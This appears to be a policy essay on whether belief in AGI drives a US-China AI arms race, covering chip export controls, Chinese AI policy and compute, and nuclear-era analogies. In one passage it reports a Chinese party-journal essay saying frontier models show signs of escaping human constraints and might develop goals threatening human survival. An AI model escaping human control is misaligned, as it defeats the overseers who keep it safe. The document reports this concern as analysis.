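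In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the Biden administration's last major step on chips and a much broader one than its first. Gupta and Reddie explain that the framework gave trusted allies easier access to advanced chips, denied them to countries of concern and set quotas for everyone else. It also covered exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains the weights can use them to run the model. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, saying that the rules burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations.

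### A race for dominance without AGI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but it never mentions AGI. The plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large organizations, as a bottleneck. It also proposes exporting American chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. Its aim is for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems and to lead in using them.

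America's AI Action Plan encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This makes sense if winning means getting other countries to build on American technology. It would make much less sense if the White House expected AGI to give its first owner control over every rival, because a foreign government could download a model close to the frontier.

The plan's policy on chips is stricter. It calls for better enforcement of export controls and describes denying advanced compute to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". But in December 2025, less than six months after releasing the plan, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

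These sales, like xAI's decision to rent data centers to Anthropic, are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI and easier to understand as part of a race for markets. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to develop its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Other members of the administration disagreed with him about AGI, so the sales aren't evidence of a single official view.

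### Early access and withdrawn models

In June 2026, the administration began to restrict American models as well. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls the executive order of June 2 a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The order encourages developers to let the government and trusted partners examine new models early, so they can find and fix software weaknesses. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities to determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

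The order's stated reason, quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, is "national security considerations that require coordinated action across executive departments and agencies". The order addresses the danger of models that are good at hacking, whether or not they are close to AGI. It rules out mandatory licensing, and the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, on the grounds that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

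Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5.

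The government's motive is unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. But relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad, and the article does not establish whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company. A ban on foreign users may also have been meant to protect an American lead.

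If there was a plan, officials prepared badly for it. The Harvard Law Review considers the export rules a strained legal basis for the ban. The Biden administration's diffusion framework included a category for model weights that might have been a clearer basis, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the framework.

Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The administration's pressure is evidence against the idea that Washington puts speed above everything else. It is weaker evidence against an AGI race, because OpenAI could still use the model in its own research.

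The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials have added AGI or self-improving AI to their concerns.

The latest chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. Officials could support the rule because they fear Chinese AGI, because they fear Chinese cyberattacks, or because they want American companies to stay ahead. The rule is hard to reconcile with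 the H200 sales, since the same government had agreed to send advanced chips to China itself.

### Who promoted the race story

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, so Wang had a commercial interest in the government feeling threatened.

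Transformer found that American technology companies have long cited competition with China when lobbying the government. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the 2025 action plan and used it to support every proposal.

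Much of Transformer's investigation comes from *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Hashim is also Transformer's editor, so the article and the paper should count as one investigation.

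The investigation shows convincingly that companies promoted the story and stood to gain from it. Its evidence that they changed officials' minds is weaker, partly because companies wanted different things. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls, while Nvidia has called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Both could cite the race with China to support their positions. In 2022, the government adopted controls that cost Nvidia sales, and in 2025 it gave Nvidia much of what it wanted.

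Some of the influence also came from people with little commercial stake in AI. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which was worried about global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND and supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. It had also given $30 million to OpenAI, so this network was not entirely separate from the industry. Jason Matheny, one of the people whose work led to the 2022 controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford. It would be unfair to treat such people's concern as marketing, even if they expected AGI too soon. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

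Buchanan gave the officials' side to ChinaTalk, saying that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said that in justifying them, the administration talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before it even considered very powerful AI. He also denied that the 2022 CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for American chip research and manufacturing, was about AGI. Its purpose was to make the country less dependent on foreign factories. Sullivan had pointed out that the act cost more than the Manhattan Project in real terms, so the government was willing to spend on that scale for ordinary industrial and security reasons.

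Buchanan has an obvious interest in defending a policy he helped make. He shows only that officials had good reasons apart from AGI, and they may have had AGI in mind too. He says the scaling laws persuaded him that computing power was decisive. But someone can believe that more compute will keep making AI more useful to armies and spies without believing that it will produce AGI.

### What would have happened without the belief

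AGI's absence from the rule is only weak evidence that nobody was thinking about it. An official who feared Chinese AGI in 2022 would still have had good reason to write about nuclear weapons, because other departments, courts and allies already took them seriously.

The 2022 controls came out before ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that AGI became a much greater concern among senior Biden officials after ChatGPT's release. Buchanan recalls that when his group made its case, few people in government cared about AI because they were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. His group supplied the idea, but the people who had to approve it probably had more familiar threats in mind.

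The United States would probably have imposed some kind of chip controls in 2022 even if nobody in Washington had believed in AGI. Relations with China were poor, earlier restrictions on supercomputers provided a precedent, and the sanctions on Russia had made export controls look effective. But without the belief in scaling, the controls might well have come later or focused less on AI chips.

The change of administration offers a rough test of whether beliefs about AGI affected later policy. Both administrations competed with China over AI, but the Biden officials who took AGI seriously tried to deny it chips, while some of Trump's advisers who doubted that AGI was near preferred to sell them. We would expect this difference if fear of AGI, and not only rivalry with China, motivated the strictest controls. But Trump's advisers also had close ties to technology investors, and the government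 was to receive part of the revenue, which could also explain the preference for selling chips.

The diffusion framework is the decision most likely to have depended on beliefs about AGI. Its limits on chip sales to most of the world were costly for American companies and annoyed friendly governments. Fear of Chinese missiles would hardly seem to justify the limits, but fear that China might reach AGI first through data centers in other countries could. The officials who issued the framework had also spent two years hearing that AGI might be close. But a wish to stop smuggling and keep the AI industry under American control could explain part of the decision.

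Neither the 2025 action plan nor the H200 sales depended on a belief in AGI, and the sales would have been less likely if Trump and his advisers had firmly believed in it. Models that could find weaknesses in software were reason enough for the June 2026 order. The commission's Manhattan Project proposal makes no sense without AGI, but recommending a project to Congress is a much smaller commitment than deciding to spend $80 billion a year.

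## Whether China is racing to AGI

The American case for racing rests on the assumption that China is racing too, or soon will be. China is therefore the hardest test of the claim that belief in scaling drives an arms race. If its government competes hard in AI without expecting more compute to produce AGI, something else must drive its effort. If it isn't trying to reach AGI first, the US government may be the only one of the two that is racing.

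ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) presents a debate between a believer and a skeptic over whether China is racing to AGI, and finds the skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. It also objects to treating China as a single actor, since some company founders dream of AGI while officials mostly want practical results.

### What the government pays for

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, on getting people to use their models, and on building AI into cars, phones and robots. Government policy encourages this. The AI Plus initiative supports the use of AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other "embodied AI" a target industry. Brookings fellow Kyle I. Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers did not have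 AGI as their goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

Official Chinese documents rarely mention AGI. According to Personal Learnings, a site that reproduces writing on Chinese policy, neither the AI Plus initiative nor Xi Jinping's remarks at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025 referred to it directly. The Politburo called for developing AGI in spring 2023, but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. A few months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" alongside the metaverse, and ChinaTalk reports that the projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 chips by 2025. American companies were building clusters about a hundred times larger.

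Chinese officials might avoid discussing AGI so as not to alarm Washington, so the trade-offs they have accepted are better evidence than their statements. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a license to release it to the public. More recently, after the United States agreed to sell China H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government would be unlikely to turn away chips on that scale if it expected AGI within a few years and a permanent lead for whoever built it. It might do so if it were preparing for a longer contest, because relying on American chips would leave it vulnerable to the next ban.

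Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped trace how American technology companies promoted the race with China, has found that claims of a US-China race to AGI come almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States. This makes it unlikely that the two governments are openly racing each other to AGI, though it can't rule out a secret program. Chinese writers do talk about competition. Zhou Li (2026) wrote for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club that the major countries all see AI as a way to seize the "commanding heights" of future development and are competing fiercely. But he describes a contest over models, electricity and industrial strength, which a government could want to win without any theory of AGI.

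### Who in China wants AGI

Several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". The founder of Zhipu, another leading developer, said his company researches superintelligence and how to align it.

Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He expects AGI to be able to do more than 80% of what people can do, and since wages make up about half of the world's GDP, he thinks it would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba committed $52.4 billion to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That comes to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

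Those figures are hard to reconcile with what some Americans told Congress. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told members of the House that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant military budgets, but American companies spend more on AI than Chinese companies do.

State funding is harder to interpret. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced a five-year program worth one trillion yuan ($140 billion), and its chairman called large models a pillar of national security. But the program also covers robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. A few well-connected scientists describe the goal in grander terms. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the field was moving from weak to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in great-power competition.

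Spending on robots doesn't necessarily mean China has given up on AGI, either. Forrest and Caravello's *Embodied Intelligence* discusses research from Georgetown's CSET on Chinese efforts to reach AGI through robotics and other embodied AI. On this theory, a system becomes general by learning to act in the physical world. Some local governments have also announced AGI programs that would explore brain-inspired methods, although their stated uses are mostly routine, such as health care and city management. Officials who support such work could be pursuing AGI while rejecting the scaling hypothesis.

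The developers' ambitions have grown since ChinaTalk staged its debate. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, they may not hold the further belief that leads from AGI to an arms race, that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. A company that expects AGI to be only about as capable as people has good reason to build it but much less reason to expect such dominance.

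### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

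The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which Rendall and colleagues had considered possible a month earlier. But it reads more like fear of the technology than a wish to build it first. Qing Yuan stresses that no country can manage these risks alone, and complains that "individual countries" have repeatedly imposed export controls, damaging the trust needed for cooperation on military AI.

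But the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Its concluding proposals, which *Qiushi*'s website reprinted on November 27, include keeping AI under human control and drawing red lines, but also leaving industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan suggests that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Starting there might build trust, but it would not limit anyone's training runs.

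Diplomacy may partly explain the essay's timing, since Xi met Trump three days after it appeared. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But China's concern predates the summit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic.

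Leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence have reason to seek an agreement if they think it would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but reason to hurry if they think the Americans might manage to control it. The essay supports the first view, but one article in a party journal can't show which view would prevail if talks failed.

### Nearly the same models on much less compute

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing capacity for Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling units to work out how much power its computers could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips those computers contained. They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia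 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Even so, Horinger is a sign of change. ChinaTalk's skeptic argued in early 2025 that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips because they didn't believe in AGI. The skeptic said China had enough chips but scattered them across small sites. Horinger now has 100,000 chips, although they are weaker than Nvidia's and the campus probably serves many customers.

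Chinese developers also use compute outside sites like Horinger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), a little more than an eighth of the world's AI compute. Slightly over a million of these are in data centers abroad, which Chinese companies use remotely. Chinese chipmakers supplied about 900,000, companies bought about 460,000 legally from foreign suppliers, and smugglers brought in about 450,000. The figures for smuggling and remote use are very uncertain, but comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 clearly exaggerates the disadvantage of a Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

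China's best public models are nonetheless close behind the American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind on average since January.

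A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose a Chinese developer always has a sixth as much compute as its American competitor, which is about the ratio of China's total compute to the rest of the world's. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so if nothing else mattered, the Chinese developer would be 13 to 16 months behind. But better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months. If both developers had the same methods, the gap would shrink to seven to nine months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into Kimi K3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5.1, so the real ratio could be quite different.

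Three months is well below either estimate, but public scores probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. That is about what the calculation predicts. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and the leading American companies now have much stronger unreleased models.

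Chinese developers have also made their models more efficient, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Some have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation only partly explains the small gap between Chinese and American models, since the Chinese companies have published innovations that American AI leaders recognize. To the extent that distillation does explain it, Chinese developers may find it easier to follow American developers than to overtake them, because they still need better models to copy.

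The small gap fits poorly with the strict scaling hypothesis, which implies that the side with far more chips should be far ahead. It fits better with the weaker premise that scale and new methods work together. It also gives less reason to believe that the first to reach AGI will keep a lasting lead, at least until AI can improve itself. A Chinese official who sees developers stay within a few months of the leaders at a fraction of the cost could reasonably decide that coming second is good enough.

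### How China responded to the chip controls

The Chinese government launched its first large semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the American export controls of October 2022. It wanted to rely less on foreign technology whatever the United States did, so the controls can explain only part of its later investment in chips.

Their effect is easiest to see in what Chinese companies obtained after each new rule. These are ChinaTalk's estimates, in H100 equivalents:

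| American rule | What Chinese companies obtained next | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on chips such as Nvidia's A100 | A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the rule | 155,000 |
| October 2023: limits on the A800 and H800 | H20s, a weaker Nvidia design, bought until April 2025 | 224,000 |
| | Better chips, smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 |
| 2025: H20 ban | Better chips, smuggled during 2025 | 312,000 |

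Smuggling rose in 2025 both because of the H20 ban and because the chips smugglers could get had become more powerful.

The controls also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own chips. The third round of the state semiconductor fund was worth $47 billion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward its plans for new chips, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it has postponed selling them abroad. Yang Jianlei (2026) argued in a party journal that outside pressure often encourages innovation and could free China from the Western habit of simply piling up compute and electricity. He may believe this, but China also has an obvious reason to say it doesn't need more chips, since it can't buy enough of them.

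Chinese companies would probably still prefer American chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep training on Western hardware whenever they can get it, partly because Chinese chips come with unreliable software. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Huawei is also far from catching up with Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect it to produce only about 4% as much computing power. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead in the supply of the fast memory these chips need will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that its lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

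Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe a cycle that looks much like an arms race, in which each side's response to the same chip gave the other another reason to continue. American export controls led Nvidia to make the H800 chip, which DeepSeek used to train a very good model. American officials took this as proof that the controls had gaps and should be tighter, while Chinese state media said it proved that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on itself.

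The United States tried to reduce China's capability, and China tried to replace what it had lost. This is a cycle of action and reaction, but in an arms race the two sides would have been building up to match each other. A country that lost its oil imports would drill for oil whether or not it was racing anyone. Without the export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips and have more compute today. The controls may have sped up China's chip industry while slowing its AI build-up.

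There is less evidence that either country builds data centers because the other does. The Bank of China announced its program in the same month as Stargate, so it had probably planned much of the program before Stargate was announced. Some U.S. officials did respond to DeepSeek's success by calling for faster construction, but the largest American companies were already expanding to meet demand.

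China's response to losing access to chips in foreign data centers may be a better test of whether it is racing to AGI. In October 2026, ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that China's remote access to foreign compute would grow from about one million H100 equivalents that year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The American licensing rule of November could prevent much of that growth. If Beijing then concentrated its remaining chips in one or two companies trying to build AGI, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than anything it has done so far. Continuing to spread them among factories, hospitals and phone makers would be consistent with its published plans.

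## What past weapons and technology races show

Nuclear weapons are the most useful historical case for judging whether the pursuit of AGI through scaled compute drives arms races. American leaders thought the atomic bomb, and later the long-range missile, could be decisive, and both times they greatly overestimated their rival.

### Racing against a German bomb

Refugee physicists, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein in the United States, pressed for atomic research because they feared a Nazi bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein finds that American scientists' fear peaked in mid-1942, just as they moved from asking whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one (*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, 2015). The more confident they became that a bomb would work, the more they worried that Germany was already making one. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton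 warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about the German program. He assumed that the Germans were as capable as his colleagues and had started earlier.

The Germans knew roughly as much about the physics as the Americans, but at about the same time they decided not to give a bomb priority. They thought it would take an effort too large for Germany, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The two countries were at war with each other, yet they made opposite decisions because they disagreed about how hard a bomb would be to build. This fits Naudé and Dimitri's contest, in which a team that thinks the research is too difficult stays out.

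By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that the Americans could not safely treat this as final. Eighty years later, Michael Kuiken gave much the same reason for racing China to AGI. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, the scientist leading the Allied search for German atomic research concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

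Work on the atomic bomb continued after it was clear that there was no German bomb. The only scientist to quit at that point was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he says his colleagues' most common explanation for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this four decades later and did not claim to remember the exact words, but the aim had certainly begun to change before the scientists noticed. Arjun Makhijani reports that officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943.

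Fear of a rival helped start the Manhattan Project but was not needed to keep it going. It is harder to show that belief in a decisive weapon sustained the project, because the United States was still fighting Japan and had already paid for most of the factories, which could also explain why the work continued.

### The American monopoly and the plans of 1946

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Early in that period, it tried to trade its lead for an agreement. In March 1946, the US government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Since no country would have its own plant, inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's plant was peaceful.

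The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. His version barred any country from vetoing the punishment of violators and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterward, and it refused to give up its veto. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their territory while only the Americans had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. A UN commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out.

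The United States and the Soviet Union may never have had a real chance to agree. Stalin had ordered a greatly expanded bomb program in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. But the disagreement about who should go first would have been much easier to settle before either side had a bomb, since neither would have had an arsenal to give up.

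The writer Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, uses this history to challenge people who want the United States to reach AGI first. If it did so with China a year behind, China would know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry. The United States could then sabotage Chinese research, threaten air strikes, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth, but Gwern complains that advocates of racing seldom say which they have in mind. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, the mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Gwern notes that an attack could at least have preserved American supremacy, but the government was never going to launch one.

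Gwern also thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project, once it was obvious they had no rival, should have asked what would come next. This criticism is fair, but Gwern goes too far in calling the German threat a propaganda lie by then, since Groves still had some reason in early 1944 to doubt that the threat was gone.

Some advocates of racing, such as Aschenbrenner, propose negotiating a safety regime from a position of strength. The United States was in a strong position in 1946, but the Soviet Union chose to catch up rather than agree to a deal. An AGI might give its owner far more leverage than a handful of bombs did, but advocates who rely on that leverage have to explain how the owner would use it and whether an American president would agree to use it that way.

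### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts soon forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of ICBMs by the early 1960s, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

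In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains that the missile forecasts grew out of an earlier prediction that the Soviets would have 500 bombers by 1961. When the CIA showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many, analysts decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500. They were reluctant to drop it because they were sure the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first, which would require a large force.

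The table compares later estimates with what the Soviet Union actually had. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, gives the 1960 figures. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published, gives those for September 1961.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid to late 1961 |
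|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | about 50 |
| Most agencies, in September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force, in September 1961 | about 50 |
| Actual number, according to the historians | 4 |

The Air Force, which stood to receive the money for American missiles, gave the highest estimates, but even the services that competed with it for funding gave estimates that were far too high. British analysts came closer using much the same evidence, so American assumptions probably contributed as much to the error as missing information did.

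The Soviets also encouraged the mistake. Premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing ICBMs, when he had actually decided in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumers. The historian Timothy Naftali told the panel that Khrushchev bluffed because he feared an American attack, and that he did not realize his bluff was encouraging the Americans to build an even larger lead.

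After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs, partly because of mistaken forecasts of a missile gap. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the alarm mainly on the real Soviet successes of 1957, though the agency had an interest in defending its estimates. The decisions to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs are more revealing, because senior officials made them after spring 1961, when they understood that any gap favored the United States.

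Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, explained the number in an interview held by the National Security Archive. The commander of the bomber and missile force had wanted 10,000 missiles, and the Air Force's chief of staff had cut that to 3,000. McNamara estimated what the Soviets could build over about seven years and calculated how many missiles the United States would need to retaliate after a surprise attack. The Soviets built fewer than they could have, so the United States ended up with more than it needed. In Naftali's more political account, Kennedy asked why the country had to buy so many and was told that nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviets later sped up.

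A country that plans for what a rival could do can keep building weapons regardless of what the rival is actually doing. McNamara still defended this method in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". If both sides plan this way, every missile one side builds worsens the threat the other plans for.

McNamara believed that the American surplus eventually provoked a massive Soviet build-up, and the timing fits his view. In March 1963, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons, but by about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States. Kaplan pointed out that others think the Soviets would have built up anyway, because they had been waiting for a less cumbersome missile and the 1962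 Cuban missile crisis had painfully shown them the disadvantage of being weaker.

### Why both sides limited missile defense

In the 1960s the two countries came close to another race, over anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. It began much as the missile gap had. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for an ABM system by pointing to a Soviet system called Tallinn, although analysts could not tell whether it was meant to stop missiles or aircraft. According to the Office of the Historian, later intelligence showed that Tallinn was weak and posed no serious threat.

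McNamara thought defenses would only make both sides build more missiles. He calculated that 400 American warheads reaching the Soviet Union could destroy a third of its population and half its industry. If 400 warheads were enough to deter an attack, and a Soviet defense could stop half of all warheads, the United States would launch 800, and the Soviets would be no safer despite the money they had spent on defense.

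He made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Three months later, the United States announced a limited ABM system of its own. But in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two ABM sites and an agreement that limited missile launchers.

This is almost the reverse of the belief behind an AGI race. Both governments could accept limits because neither expected defenses to give it an advantage the other could not cancel. Each could also use satellites to check that the other was keeping its promise. But McNamara was describing his own success, and Soviet leaders may have signed partly because they feared American defenses would be better. The restraint was also narrow, since the agreements let both sides put several warheads on each missile.

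### What research on arms races finds

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race between the two world wars. It describes how quickly a country's stock of arms, x, changes when its rival has y:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

Here k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The last term, g, covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's arms, such as ambition or an old grievance. The rival's equation has the same form.

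In Richardson's model of an arms race, each country adds arms in response to its rival's stock (at rate k) and for reasons unrelated to the rival (g), while its own stock slows further building (at rate a). If the two countries are identical and k is smaller than a, both stocks settle at g/(a − k). With a = 1 and g = 10, each country ends up with 10 units if it ignores the other (k = 0), 20 if k is 0.5, and 100 if k is 0.9. If k is equal to a or larger, the build-up never stops. When both countries are arming, it is hard to tell whether k or g is responsible, and the same problem arises with American and Chinese spending on AI. The Manhattan Project after 1943 seems to have been driven by g. In the missile gap, the United States reacted to Soviet missiles that existed mostly in its own estimates. The model cannot account for the ABM treaty, because its countries react mechanically and never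 foresee where the race is going.

Scholars disagree about what causes arms races and whether they lead to war. Some blame races on the security dilemma, others on states that want to overturn the existing order. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Michael Wallace, 1979) studied 99 serious disputes involving major powers. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war many times, once for every pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl's 1983 reanalysis found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars began without such a build-up. Even a strong correlation would not show that races cause wars, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm.

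The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many races wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely. He also argues that racing can make sense for a country that only wants security, for example when attacking is easier than defending or when a new technology makes the leader's existing weapons obsolete. People who expect AGI to be decisive think it will create both conditions, so on Glaser's account racing could be reasonable if their forecast is right. American officials in 1957 also thought a new weapon had made their bombers vulnerable, and they were wrong mainly about how many of these weapons the Soviets had.

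### Where AI is different

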